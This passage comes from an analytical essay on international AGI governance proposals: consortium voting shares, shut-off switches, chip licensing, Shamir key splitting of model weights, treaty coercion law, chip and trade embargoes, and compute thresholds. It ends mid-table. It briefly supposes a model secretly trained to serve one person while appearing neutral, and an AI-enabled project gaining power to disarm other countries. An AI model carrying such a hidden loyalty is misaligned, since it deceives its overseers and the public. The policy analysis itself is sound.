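The list omits some important decisions. One is whether to pause a training run, although MacAskill gives the ability to pause as a main reason for having the project. Another is whether a member may train a model above 10^27 FLOP outside the project. The draft allows this if the consortium approves and can check that the model will not be able to automate AI research. The consortium can also move the threshold. Since anything not listed needs only a simple majority, the United States could approve its own companies' outside training runs by itself, unless the members agreed to treat such approvals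 as "enforcement".

The draft also does not specify whether using a model inside the project counts as deploying it. An intelligence explosion would begin with internal use, when the project put its own models to work on AI research. Members could deal with some of these gaps in the project's responsible scaling policy, which sets safety conditions for building more capable models and also needs two-thirds of the votes.

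### When one country has two-thirds

If every share carries a vote, the United States could not pass a major decision alone. It has 52% of the votes and would need another 14.7 percentage points. The other founders have 15. With all of their votes it would reach 67%, just over the threshold, and it would fall short if any founder with more than a third of a point refused. It could also seek votes elsewhere, for instance from a government that had bought a large stake.

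Some shares probably have no voting rights, however. The draft treaty offers influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. Countries in good standing are not members, so their 10% probably carries no votes. Any shares that companies buy carry none either. If *V* is the percentage of equity with voting rights, the American share of the vote is 52/*V*, which reaches two-thirds when *V* falls to 78.

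| Which shares vote | Equity voting (*V*) | US share of the vote | Extra points the US needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| All except the 23%, if companies buy it | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Only the founders' shares | 67 | 77.6% | None |

If countries in good standing have no vote, companies need to buy only 12 of the 23 percentage points for sale for the United States to pass major decisions alone. This could happen without anyone planning it, because the draft invites companies worth more than $1 trillion. Most of them are American, and they have more money to invest than most governments do. The problem is worse at the start because the shares are sold in stages. None of the 23% has been sold when the project opens, so if unsold shares cast no votes, the United States begins with at least 67.5%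 of the vote.

Under the draft treaty it could then choose the developer, release the weights or amend the treaty without a single foreign vote.

A second rule in the plan would prevent this. In MacAskill's summary, a major decision also needs the agreement of at least two-thirds of the founding members. With nine founders that means six, so the United States would need five others. Any four founders could block a decision, including the four chip-supply countries (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) acting together. New Zealand's consent would count as much as Japan's, and it would not matter who had bought the remaining shares.

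This founders' rule is the real check on American power, but the draft treaty omits it, probably by accident, and requires only two-thirds of the vote share for major decisions. The treaty, not the summary, would bind governments, so a founder that signed the current draft would have much less protection than it expected.

Drafters could instead require two-thirds of all equity, including equity that carries no vote. The American 52% would then never be enough on its own. But if companies held the 23% and countries in good standing had no vote, only 67 points could be cast in favour and almost every founder would have a veto, so the founders' rule is more workable.

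The other members could not outvote the United States, which always holds a majority of the votes. Every decision needs at least a majority, and enforcement needs two-thirds, so the consortium could not punish the United States for breaking the treaty unless the United States agreed.

### Why anyone would accept 52%

MacAskill chose the number because he thinks the United States would refuse anything less. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the core idea is to give other countries real influence over a few decisions and let the United States run the project day to day, which should also make the project faster.

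International bodies often give one member a large share of the votes, but outright majorities are less common. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) is an informal survey that relies partly on conversations with language models, so its details need checking, but the next two comparisons are well known. At the International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in financial trouble, amendments need 85% of the votes, and the United States is the only member large enough to block them alone. At ITER, the fusion reactor project in France, the European Union has about 45% of the votes and no other member has more than about 10%, but many questions require unanimity. In the original Intelsat, the United States also had a dominant share but needed some votes from other members.

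The survey finds a drawback in each voting rule. States join readily when decisions require unanimity, because they can block anything they oppose, but such bodies are slow. Majority voting is quick, but states that expect to lose votes stay away. Weighted voting attracts powerful states, but weaker members are easier to exploit and comply less. The survey suggests that the United States stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, because the Authority would not weight its votes, although the country had other objections too.

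Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives two further arguments for fixing voting weights in advance. With one vote per country, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. With one vote per person, a country could gain power by growing its population, which might become very easy if AI systems counted as citizens. However, fixed weights could eventually bear little relation to how many people each government represents.

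### Shut-off switches

A government that controls the buildings can ignore a vote, so MacAskill adds physical checks. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. He worries that the United States might take full control of the machines once they had produced AGI.

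The plan does not specify whether one leader could use a switch alone. If one leader could, New Zealand's prime minister could stop the whole project during an unrelated trade dispute, despite the country's very small share of the equity. If several leaders had to agree, a government planning a seizure might have time to disconnect the switch before they agreed.

In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the plan, MacAskill says that the United States might refuse the switches. He offers a milder variant, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy its own if it thinks others are breaking the agreement. If the fractions followed the founders' equity, the other eight would own 22% of the chips, and destroying them would leave the United States with the remaining 78%. If the other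 eight owned every chip outside the United States, the United States would still keep half. Either way, the threat would delay an American breakaway and make it more expensive, but would not prevent it.

Licensed chips would be harder to seize because they stop working unless somebody keeps renewing their permission. Under the scheme in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a licence is a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computation. Once the chip has used that amount, it stops or slows down until it gets another licence. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across each chip, each controlling some essential circuitry, so that an attacker would have to defeat a great many at once. A later version could require several independent parties to approve each licence. Belfield describes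 a similar arrangement in which chips begin a frontier training run only after all parties have approved it cryptographically.

If six of the nine founders had to sign every licence, a government that seized a data centre could use the chips only until the current licence ran out. Under a 30-day licence, it could have up to 30 days, which might be long enough to do a lot of damage with a very capable model. A one-day licence would be much safer, but the founders would have to renew it every day, and any four of them could halt the project over an unrelated dispute.

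These chips do not exist yet in the form the consortium would need. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes enforcement built into hardware as "largely theoretical", and new chips take years to design and longer to replace the old ones. Renewals also require each chip to send out about 10 kilobytes, which is awkward for a site cut off from outside networks to prevent leaks. A consortium founded in the next few years would have to begin with ordinary switches and guards.

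### Splitting the key to the weights

MacAskill would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could read them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. He suggests using Shamir's Secret Sharing, a cryptographic method. In practice, the project would split the encryption key among the founders, not the weights themselves.

In a simple case, there are three holders, and any two of them can recover the secret. If the secret is 7, the shares can come from a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x*. The three holders receive the line's heights at 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16 respectively. Any two holders can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the axis at 7. One holder alone learns nothing about the secret, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere.

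For six of nine, the project needs a curve that six points fix and five do not:

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

In the polynomial *f*, the constant term *s* is the key and the five other coefficients are random. The first founder receives *f*(1), the second *f*(2), and so on up to *f*(9). Any six founders can combine their shares to work out the polynomial and calculate *f*(0), which is *s*. Five founders learn nothing about the key, because every possible key fits some curve through their five points. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that the size of a share reveals nothing about the key. The founders can still recover the key if they lose up to three shares, but if they lose four, they can never decrypt the weights.

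The split key treats the founders equally, although their votes are unequal. Of the 84 possible groups of six, 28 leave out the United States, so six of its partners could unlock the weights over its objection if they had a copy of the encrypted file. The shut-off switches would let the other founders stop the project without American consent, but the split key would also let them use its models, so the United States would probably resist the split key. It could ask for a two-part key, holding one part itself and dividing the other so that any five of the remaining eight founders could rebuild it. Unlocking the weights would still take six founders, but the United States would have to be one of them.

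Splitting the key protects weights in storage much better than weights in use. To run a model or continue training it, the chips need the unencrypted weights. Once six founders have unlocked them, whoever controls the machines can try to copy them, and the founders cannot take back their consent. Some chips can keep data encrypted everywhere except inside the processor, which makes copying harder, but the members would then depend on the chip's designer, probably an American company. Computing directly on encrypted data is also possible, but much slower.

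The project will be running its newest model constantly for testing and research, so the model is most likely to be in use, with readable weights in the American data centres, when a seizure would be most tempting. Split keys therefore defend well against the theft of an archived model but only weakly against the American takeover that MacAskill had in mind, unless the founders also controlled the chips through short licences.

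### A council of two, and a consortium without a voting rule

In the MIRI draft agreement, nobody can outvote the United States or China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* creates an Executive Council whose only initial members are those two countries. They must agree on every new policy, on the budget and on the choice of a Director-General, who serves a four-year term and runs a technical body. Either country can veto that body's decisions. The Council can invite other countries to take part in debates and may admit new members later, but until then no other country has a vote.

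The two powers also have a say in individual projects. Training runs above 10^24 FLOP are illegal, and a run between 10^22 and 10^24 needs written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both present on site. A French university that wanted to use a hundred H100s for a month would need American and Chinese approval. The technical body can also exempt activities it considers safe, even above the legal limit, and only a Council member can veto an exemption. Other governments may reasonably fear that the two powers would agree on exemptions that suited them both.

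Deadlock is less dangerous under a ban than in a project that builds AI, because the existing limits stay in force when the two sides cannot agree. But MIRI estimates that better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given capability by about two-thirds a year. If that continued through two years of deadlock, a legal training run could produce a model that would have needed nine times the limit at the start. The draft tries to slow this by restricting research. It also lets the Director-General tighten the rules at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both Council members approve it. Negotiators also argued over great-power vetoes in 1946, when the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for nuclear energy.

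Hausenloy and colleagues give MAGIC no voting rule. They say it would choose its scientists by expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks and, where possible, nationality. *Taking control* promises "democratic oversight", with development going ahead once world leaders and AI experts have judged it safe. But the leaders may disagree with the experts or with each other.

This omission is serious because the laboratory is supposed to stop whenever it cannot prove its models safe, and somebody has to decide what counts as proof. With one vote per state, countries without an AI industry could outvote the United States and China, so those two would probably stay out. Giving each of them a veto would make MAGIC resemble MIRI's Council. Weighted votes would raise the same question of how to divide the votes as Intelsat for AGI.

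### Would a consortium concentrate too much power?

Forethought published a strong objection to centralisation before it published MacAskill's plan. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concluded that merging Western AGI development into one project was "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power too much, but stressed how uncertain this conclusion was.

One argument against a single project is that competitors restrain one another in ways that rules cannot. Rival developers have the expertise, and a motive, to expose each other's misconduct. For example, someone inside a project might secretly train a model to serve one person while appearing neutral, and fewer outsiders could detect this if there were only one project. Competition also pushes companies to sell their best systems to the public, while a monopoly could keep them for itself. A single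 project would also work more closely with the US government than any one of several companies would, which would make a coup easier.

A well-designed project could reduce these dangers by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and by publishing its risk analyses. Its founders could also forbid it to lobby, buy political advertising or invest in the media. But the 2024 note points out that such safeguards are policies, which a project can drop once it is powerful enough. It could not remove a competitor just by changing its own policies.

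MacAskill's main reply is that several governments should share control. *AGI and World Government* argues that if one member became more authoritarian, the others could oppose it. It also argues that private development would not be a safe alternative, because a company's AGI might answer to the chief executive or the largest shareholders. The government would probably take over anyway, in a hurry and without foreign partners.

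The same Forethought note explains why the voting rules could matter so much. The project's board would have the final say over how its AI behaved. If that AI then improved very quickly, the project might gain a large enough lead to disarm other countries and decide what happened to them. Rules written for a research venture would then be the constitution of a world government. The note calls this speculative but worth taking seriously.

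I find the reply convincing only if the other governments can stop the leading one. They often could not under the numbers in the draft treaty. A project in which the United States holds 52%, hosts half the machines and can pass major decisions alone is close to an American project with foreign investors. The reply would be much stronger if the treaty included the founders' rule and the rule covered pauses and internal use of models.

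The two positions could also both be right, because the 2024 note compares one project with several, while *AGI and World Government* compares a project run by many governments with one run by a single government.

The case for limiting control to a coalition of democracies is weaker. *AGI and World Government* argues that a coalition of a hundred million people would represent 10^8 times as many people as a single ruler, while including all eight billion would add only about another factor of ten to a hundred. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. But opinion surveys are a poor guide to how governments would vote on a board, and the billions of people excluded would have no way to object if the coalition treated them badly.

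MIRI responds to the charge of authoritarianism by arguing that a ban leaves no superintelligence for anyone to seize. Its researchers expect that, on the present course, one to ten people could control such a system. They admit that governments could abuse the powers a ban requires, such as tracking chips and monitoring researchers, and they propose narrow legal authority, transparency and multilateral control as safeguards. Those powers are dangerous, but citizens and courts have at least some experience of resisting similar ones.

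MacAskill has become less sure of the idea. In the newsletter version, Forethought added that he now thinks an intelligence explosion driven by software alone may be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment. If AI improves gradually, rivals have time to catch up, so a single project is less likely to end up ruling the world, and there is also less reason to create one.

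## How could states be made to join?

Governments cannot enrol another state in a treaty against its will, because Article 34 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) requires that state's consent. "Mandatory membership" of an AI consortium can therefore mean only that the rules bind states once they have joined, or that members put so much pressure on outsiders that few are willing to stay out.

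### What pressure the law allows

Article 52 of the Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by unlawfully using or threatening force. Before the First World War, a treaty that a victor imposed by force was generally as valid as any other. *The Nullity of Treaties Imposed by Unlawful Coercion, in Historical Perspective* (Yáñez-Barnuevo, 2022) traces the change to the Kellogg-Briand Treaty of 1928, in which states renounced war, and especially to the UN Charter's ban on the threat or use of force. The coerced state cannot keep the clauses it likes, and it can still object after years of complying with the treaty. A state that joined because of fraud loses the right to object if it learns the facts and accepts the treaty anyway.

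This rule matters for the MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would let members use force, as a last resort, against outsiders who tried to build superintelligence. MIRI's researchers regard such force as self-defence. If a court disagreed, a state that had joined because it feared an airstrike could argue that its membership was void.

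Article 52 does not cover economic pressure. Several developing countries wanted to include it, but the conference instead adopted a separate declaration condemning pressure "in any form, whether military, political, or economic" to make a state conclude a treaty (United Nations, 1969). The declaration is part of the conference's Final Act rather than the Convention, so breaching it does not make a treaty void. The *Declaration on Principles of International Law Concerning Friendly Relations* (United Nations, 1970) also recalls a duty to refrain from economic coercion aimed at a state's political independence, yet governments routinely impose sanctions. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not breach the customary rule against intervention, although it did breach an older treaty between the two countries. A consortium could therefore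 cut trade with outsiders without endangering its own treaty, but it might violate earlier trade agreements.

### What members and compliant outsiders would get

The mildest way to attract states is to reserve benefits for members. In MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", published by Forethought, members receive profits in proportion to their investment, influence over decisions and the right to buy frontier chips (H100s or better). Non-members in good standing receive a fraction of the profits, paid access to models that the project opens up, trade in AI-made products and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. To be in good standing, a non-member must verifiably not have tried to train a model above 10^27 FLOP without the consortium's permission, and must not have attacked members, for example by hacking them.

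This arrangement fits treaty law well. Under Article 36 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty can offer conditional rights to states outside it, and those states are presumed to accept. A state could therefore receive the benefits without signing or ratifying anything. If it later started a huge training run, it would lose them without having broken a promise.

Most governments would give up almost nothing to be members in good standing. Training a model with 10^27 FLOP would take a million H100s about 29 days. By Epoch AI's count for October 2025, only the United States had that many chips, and China would have had to run all its known machines for about four months to train such a model.

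The profits would be worth much more per person in small countries than in large ones. If the project earned $1 trillion a year and all 184 UN members other than the nine founders stayed outside in good standing, their 10% would be $100 billion. Half of that would be split equally and half by population. Each state would get $272 million from the equal half, plus about $6.70 per inhabitant. Iceland would receive nearly $700 a person and India about $7. The offer could win over dozens of small states but would do little to persuade the large ones that might one day train a frontier model.

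The benefits are also insecure. Article 37 lets the members withdraw an outsider's rights unless they originally meant those rights to be permanent. Two-thirds of the consortium's votes would decide who was in good standing. The promise about sovereignty would matter most once the project had superintelligence, when no outsider could enforce it. Governments will also remember that the US government cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models in 2026.

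The MIRI draft offers members continued use of AI chips under supervision. Its technical body would normally approve chip sales between members, and MIRI suggests also offering access to the coalition's computing clusters and technical help for poorer countries. The Executive Council's members would pay the regular budget. But every member would have to declare any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days and house it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many universities that will never come near 10^27 FLOP.

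### Shutting outsiders out of trade and chips

Members-only benefits leave outsiders no worse off than before, so most proposals add penalties. Scholefield and colleagues describe a scheme by Robert Trager and others in which an international body certifies states that regulate AI properly. To keep its certificate, a state must restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. The scheme draws on research that found treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement.

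MIRI proposes banning imports of AI services from non-member countries, partly to protect the coalition's own companies. A company outside the treaty could spend less on safety, undercut its rivals and give them a reason to lobby their governments against joining. MacAskill would go further and exclude countries not in good standing from all AI-related trade. That might be a tolerable penalty now, but if AI eventually helps to make most goods and services, it would amount to a general embargo.

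Denying chips is a more precise measure, because very few companies can make them. The table uses MIRI's account of the supply chain, with a rough judgement of how soon losing each supplier would affect a country.

| Step | Main suppliers | Home | When a cut-off would hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia | United States | Within months |
| Making the most advanced processors | TSMC, with about 90% of the market | Taiwan | Within months |
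| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea (the first two), United States | Once stocks ran out |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML | Netherlands | Over years, because installed machines keep working |

Under the MIRI draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the equipment for making them to non-members. Existing chips wear out and become obsolete, so a non-member's computing power would gradually shrink. Non-members would also need the technical body's approval to buy ordinary chips made on a 28-nanometre or finer process, including those in phones and many cars. Sales of chipmaking equipment between members would require the Council's consensus, because a state could otherwise join, build up a chip industry and leave.

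Denying chips to outsiders also gives them a reason to make their own. Within a year of Washington tightening its controls on sales to China, the Chinese company SMIC was producing 7-nanometre processors for a Huawei phone, according to Muhammad Amir's *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs. That is far short of producing a million AI chips, and China still had only about a fifth as much AI computing power as the United States in 2025. The controls probably slowed China without stopping it. If China joined the consortium, no remaining outsider would have a comparable chip industry, but if it stayed out, the policy would mainly affect the state best able to get around it.

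### How the two plans treat outsiders

MacAskill's plan distinguishes between outsiders that keep the core rule and those that break it. The MIRI draft mostly does not, because it allows only members to own chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised.

| | Intelsat for AGI | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| What an outsider must give up | Training runs above 10^27 FLOP without permission; attacks on members | Dangerous AI work and large stocks of AI chips |
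| What a compliant outsider gets | A share of profits, paid access to models, AI trade | Possibly the rental of monitored chips inside member countries |
| Whether it can buy advanced AI chips | No, only members can | Normally no |
| What happens if it defies the rule | It loses the benefits and all AI-related trade | Sanctions, then sabotage or force as a last resort |

Taiwan is the exception in the MIRI draft. It is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities. MIRI's researchers hope it would treat an AI agreement the same way. Without Taiwan's cooperation, the coalition would not control the factories that make most of the world's AI chips. MacAskill would invite Taiwan to join later, under the name Chinese Taipei.

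### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

The best-known treaty to grow by restricting trade with outsiders is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. Scientists suggested in 1974 that CFCs might damage the ozone layer, and the British Antarctic Survey presented evidence of the ozone hole shortly after a first convention on protecting the layer opened for signature in 1985, according to the OECD.

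The ban took effect in steps. The original version of UNEP's *Article 4* gave members one year from the protocol's entry into force to stop importing the chemicals from non-members. From 1993, developing countries in the treaty could no longer export them to non-members, and an amendment extended this to every member. The next step was to ban imports of goods containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. UNEP's current text extends the import ban to more groups of chemicals.

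These steps removed the two main advantages of staying out. An outsider could not sell to members, so it could not take over the CFC business they were giving up, and eventually it could not buy from them either. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023) describes the same two aims, encouraging ratification and preventing free riding, in the treaties on endangered species and hazardous waste.

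The protocol also exempted any non-member that a meeting of the parties found to be in full compliance. This made the ban easier to defend, since a state could avoid it by protecting the ozone layer, even without joining the protocol.

The Montreal Protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for about 82% of world consumption of the controlled chemicals. By 2009 every UN member had ratified it. Duncan Brack's study *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* concluded that the trade provisions contributed significantly to attracting members, but the trade ban was not the only incentive. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid their costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the fund was set up. Chemical companies had also found substitutes, so giving up CFCs cost less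 each year.

Trade restrictions would mostly be harder to apply to AI than to CFCs. Customs officers can stop a cylinder of CFCs, but an AI service crosses the border as data, and anyone with the model weights can copy them. Goods made with AI would be even harder to identify. The Montreal parties faced a similar problem with products made using CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, and in 1993 they judged a ban on trade in these products unfeasible (Decision V/17). A ban on "AI-related trade" would face the same difficulty across a far larger share of the economy.

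The stakes of holding out are also higher with AI than they were with CFCs. No country expected CFCs to make it the dominant world power, and one small country that kept making them would have done limited damage. A government that expects superintelligence to bring wealth and military power may accept heavy trade losses to get it, and in MIRI's view a single success by an outsider would be a disaster for everyone. Chips are the closest counterpart to CFCs, because they are physical goods made in a few factories.

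### Minimum participation

The *Montreal Protocol* (1987) could not take effect until at least 11 states had ratified it, together accounting for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled substances in 1986. This kind of clause protects early joiners and can also make holding out less attractive, because a state whose ratification is still needed knows the treaty cannot take effect without it.

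A consortium's treaty could take effect once it is ratified by states that hold a set share of the world's computing power, rather than a set share of consumption. A two-thirds threshold would not assure the United States that any other state had joined, because it holds about 75% of the total and would meet the threshold alone. China, with 15%, would have to ratify only if the threshold were above 85%, and then either country could block the treaty. Drafters could instead require ratification by both countries by name, but the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, which requires ratification by 44 named states, has never entered into force.

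The MIRI draft has no such clause, although some of its deadlines run from the day it takes effect. MIRI's researchers estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They also estimate that a pact between the United States and China without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up. These estimates suggest letting the treaty start with those two countries and treating the remaining states as urgent but not essential.

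### A Security Council resolution

The UN Security Council can impose duties on states that have signed no treaty except the UN Charter. This is consistent with the consent rule, because every UN member agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. The best example is Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously in 2004 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. Without needing ratification by any parliament, it requires every state to refuse to help non-state groups obtain such weapons, to pass laws against their efforts, and to control related materials and exports.

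A resolution like UN Security Council Resolution 1540 could order every government to stop companies from training models above a set threshold without the consortium's approval. This approach suits AI quite well, since private companies build most frontier systems. But Resolution 1540 did not take weapons away from the states that had them, and an AI version written the same way would not affect a military laboratory. Many states were also slow to pass the laws that Resolution 1540 required.

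The larger obstacle is the veto. A UN Security Council resolution needs nine of 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block it. The Council therefore cannot force any of those five to join. If they had already agreed on limits, however, a resolution could extend the limits to the other 188 UN members in a day.

### Would the United States and China join?

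MacAskill lists several benefits for the United States in Forethought's plan. Other countries would share the costs and send researchers who might otherwise refuse to help one nation dominate. American companies would get priority for chips, and ASML and TSMC might expand production if governments promised to buy their products. The cost argument is weak at the moment, because American companies can apparently raise the money without foreign governments. Chatham House, a London think tank, cites industry estimates that the largest cloud companies will spend $527 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and a projection by OpenAI's chief executive that a single future training run could cost $100 billion.

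He also suggests that a group of democracies form a coalition and then bargain with Washington. They could threaten to withhold chips and chipmaking machines, or sell them to China. They could close their markets to American AI, forbid their citizens to work on American projects or build a rival "Airbus for AGI". Some states might threaten cyberattacks or strikes on data centres.

The chip threat is weaker than it looks because TSMC makes the processors in Taiwan, and MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group. South Korea could do the most damage quickly by withholding memory. The Netherlands could stop supplying new lithography machines, but this would take years to do much harm, and the United States could retaliate because ASML makes the machines' light sources in San Diego. Selling to China, or racing ahead with less care, would create the danger the coalition wanted to prevent.

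MacAskill admits that many of these demands are "far outside the current realm of likelihood", but argues that governments would behave differently if they thought superintelligence was close and feared losing all power to whoever built it. The threats might not need to be very credible, because under his plan the United States would still control most decisions. However, he thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as something like electricity or the internet, in which case the coalition would have to rely mainly on sharing costs.

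His plan has less to offer China. Even if China bought the entire 23% stake on sale, it could not block a major decision by itself. If it chose good standing instead, it would stop frontier training and rent models from a project under American control. MIRI's draft would make China an equal with a veto, which is probably the least it would accept. But the United States would have to give up its lead, as MIRI's researchers concede.

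MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that rival states would cooperate against a common enemy, as Athens and Sparta did against Persia and the Western Allies and the Soviet Union did against Germany. It adds that governments will bear enormous costs when they are frightened enough, since the Second World War took more than 40% of American output at its peak. But Britain and the Soviet Union became allies only after Germany had invaded the Soviet Union. A ban on superintelligence would have to start before any comparable attack, so leaders would be acting on a prediction that many experts dispute. The essay accepts that the threat may not yet be clear enough to prompt cooperation.

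Chatham House thinks cooperation is close to impossible without a crisis. It argues that the United States has no incentive to restrain its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept inspectors seeing confidential model weights and training processes. But the main attraction of a treaty for the United States is that it could restrain Chinese laboratories, which American law cannot do. The objection to inspectors is a serious problem for the MIRI draft, which requires developers to show inspectors all the code and data for any training run above 10^22 FLOP.

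Amir, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs article, also expects a pause to fail because neither side could be sure that the other had stopped. He recommends limits that help a country whatever its rival does, such as crisis hotlines and human control over lethal weapons. The 2024 agreement between Washington and Beijing to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons is one such limit. An exclusivity clause is different because a state that keeps it while others cheat is worse off.

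### Smaller states and the line between pressure and coercion

Chatham House finds that many developing countries care more about getting access to AI than about regulating it, and that worry about access has also made middle powers less keen on strict rules. A consortium that controlled the best models and chips could therefore easily attract both groups. MIRI wants even harmless countries to join, because each non-member has to be monitored and could host researchers or secret projects from member states. But monitoring others is expensive for a small economy, so MIRI wants the large powers to pay for it early on.

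MacAskill argues that states would join because a country left outside an American project would have hardly any control over AGI and, at worst, "risks total disempowerment". A state that signs for that reason consents in law but has little real choice, so its political position is closer to that of a customer facing a monopoly. MacAskill concedes that his founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population".

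The Montreal ban was easier to justify, because it covered only the harmful goods and a state could escape it by complying. MacAskill's good-standing rule also lets a state escape by complying, but a ban on all AI-related trade goes far beyond dangerous training runs. The MIRI draft does worse on both counts, because a country with no AI laboratory would lose access to advanced chips merely for staying out. Heavy pressure could also make the treaty harder to enforce, since reluctant members are more likely to hide chips or leave when they can.

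MIRI could partly fix this by offering every country the arrangement it suggests for Taiwan. A state that accepted inspections could then buy chips without joining. Few states would lose much by staying out, because ordinary members of the MIRI coalition have no vote.

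## How would members check that no one is building powerful AI outside the agreement?

Members would need to know where the world's AI chips are, what the large groups of chips are computing, what the joint project does with its own machines, and whether anyone is carrying out forbidden research. An exclusivity clause is a rule about what data centres compute. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think states could not yet verify such rules, but could after about five years of serious effort. They conclude that states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources, because partners in a shared institution can see most of what it does.

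### What the thresholds mean in chips

The two most detailed designs set limits on training compute that differ by a factor of a thousand. Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" sets its limit at 10^27 FLOP, about fifty times the size of GPT-4's training run. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets its limit at 10^24 FLOP, backed by the rule against unmonitored clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents. The MIRI limit would prohibit repeating the training of some models that are already available to download. MIRI's researchers estimate that training took about 4×10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5×10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

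The table shows how long a run of each size would take if each H100 sustained 4×10^14 operations per second.

| Total FLOP | Where it is a limit | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI: approval needed above this | 18 days | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 10^23 | Earlier MIRI draft: ban on post-training above this | 6 months | 3 days | 42 minutes |
| 10^24 | MIRI: ban above this | 5 years | 29 days | 7 hours |
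| 10^27 | Intelsat for AGI: permission needed above this | 5,000 years | 79 years | 290 days |

The 16-chip rule works well for enforcing MIRI's ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, because a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would need five years to reach that threshold. It is much less useful for enforcing the approval rule, which starts at 10^22 FLOP, because the same cluster would pass that point in 18 days with no inspector present. At that scale, the treaty would depend on honest reporting.

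Post-training is further training of a model after the main run, for instance to make it better at reasoning or programming. *Article IV* of the earlier draft, from If Anyone Builds It, sets a lower computation limit for post-training than for the main run. This makes sense because post-training builds on computation already done, so a laboratory that downloaded a strong model could improve it with far less than 10^24 FLOP.

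Forethought's limit would need much less monitoring at first. Even with 100,000 H100s, a company would take most of a year to reach 10^27 FLOP, which would give inspectors months to notice. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists two proposals that ban runs above 10^27 FLOP and also cap the speed of any one cluster to slow runs down. The stricter cap is 10^19 operations per second, roughly the peak speed of 10,000 H100s. Running at 40% of peak, a cluster at that cap would need about eight years to finish a run of 10^27 FLOP.

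### Why the limits have to fall

If better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds a year, as MIRI estimates, members would have to lower the limits like this to keep the same models out of reach:

| Years after signing | Limit starting at 10^27 | H100s needed to reach it in 29 days | Limit starting at 10^24 | H100s needed to reach it in 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
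| 0 | 10^27 | 1,000,000 | 10^24 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1.1×10^26 | 111,000 | 1.1×10^23 | 111 |
| 4 | 1.2×10^25 | 12,300 | 1.2×10^22 | 12 |
| 6 | 1.4×10^24 | 1,400 | 1.4×10^21 | 1 or 2 |

After four years, a limit that started at MIRI's 10^24 would have fallen so far that 12 H100s could reach it in a month, fewer than the 16 that anyone may keep unmonitored. After six years, Forethought's limit would have fallen to about where MIRI's began. The rate is an estimate and could change, but even at half that rate, members would face the same problem later.

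Each reduction would also be politically contentious, because it would outlaw work that members' companies had been doing legally. Models trained under the old limit would remain in use, and some would be public. MIRI's research restrictions are meant to slow the process, but they are the hardest part of its treaty to check.

### The tools

No single method would be enough. The table compares the main methods by what they detect, what information the inspected state gives up, and how soon members could use them.

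| Tool | What it can find | What it reveals | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
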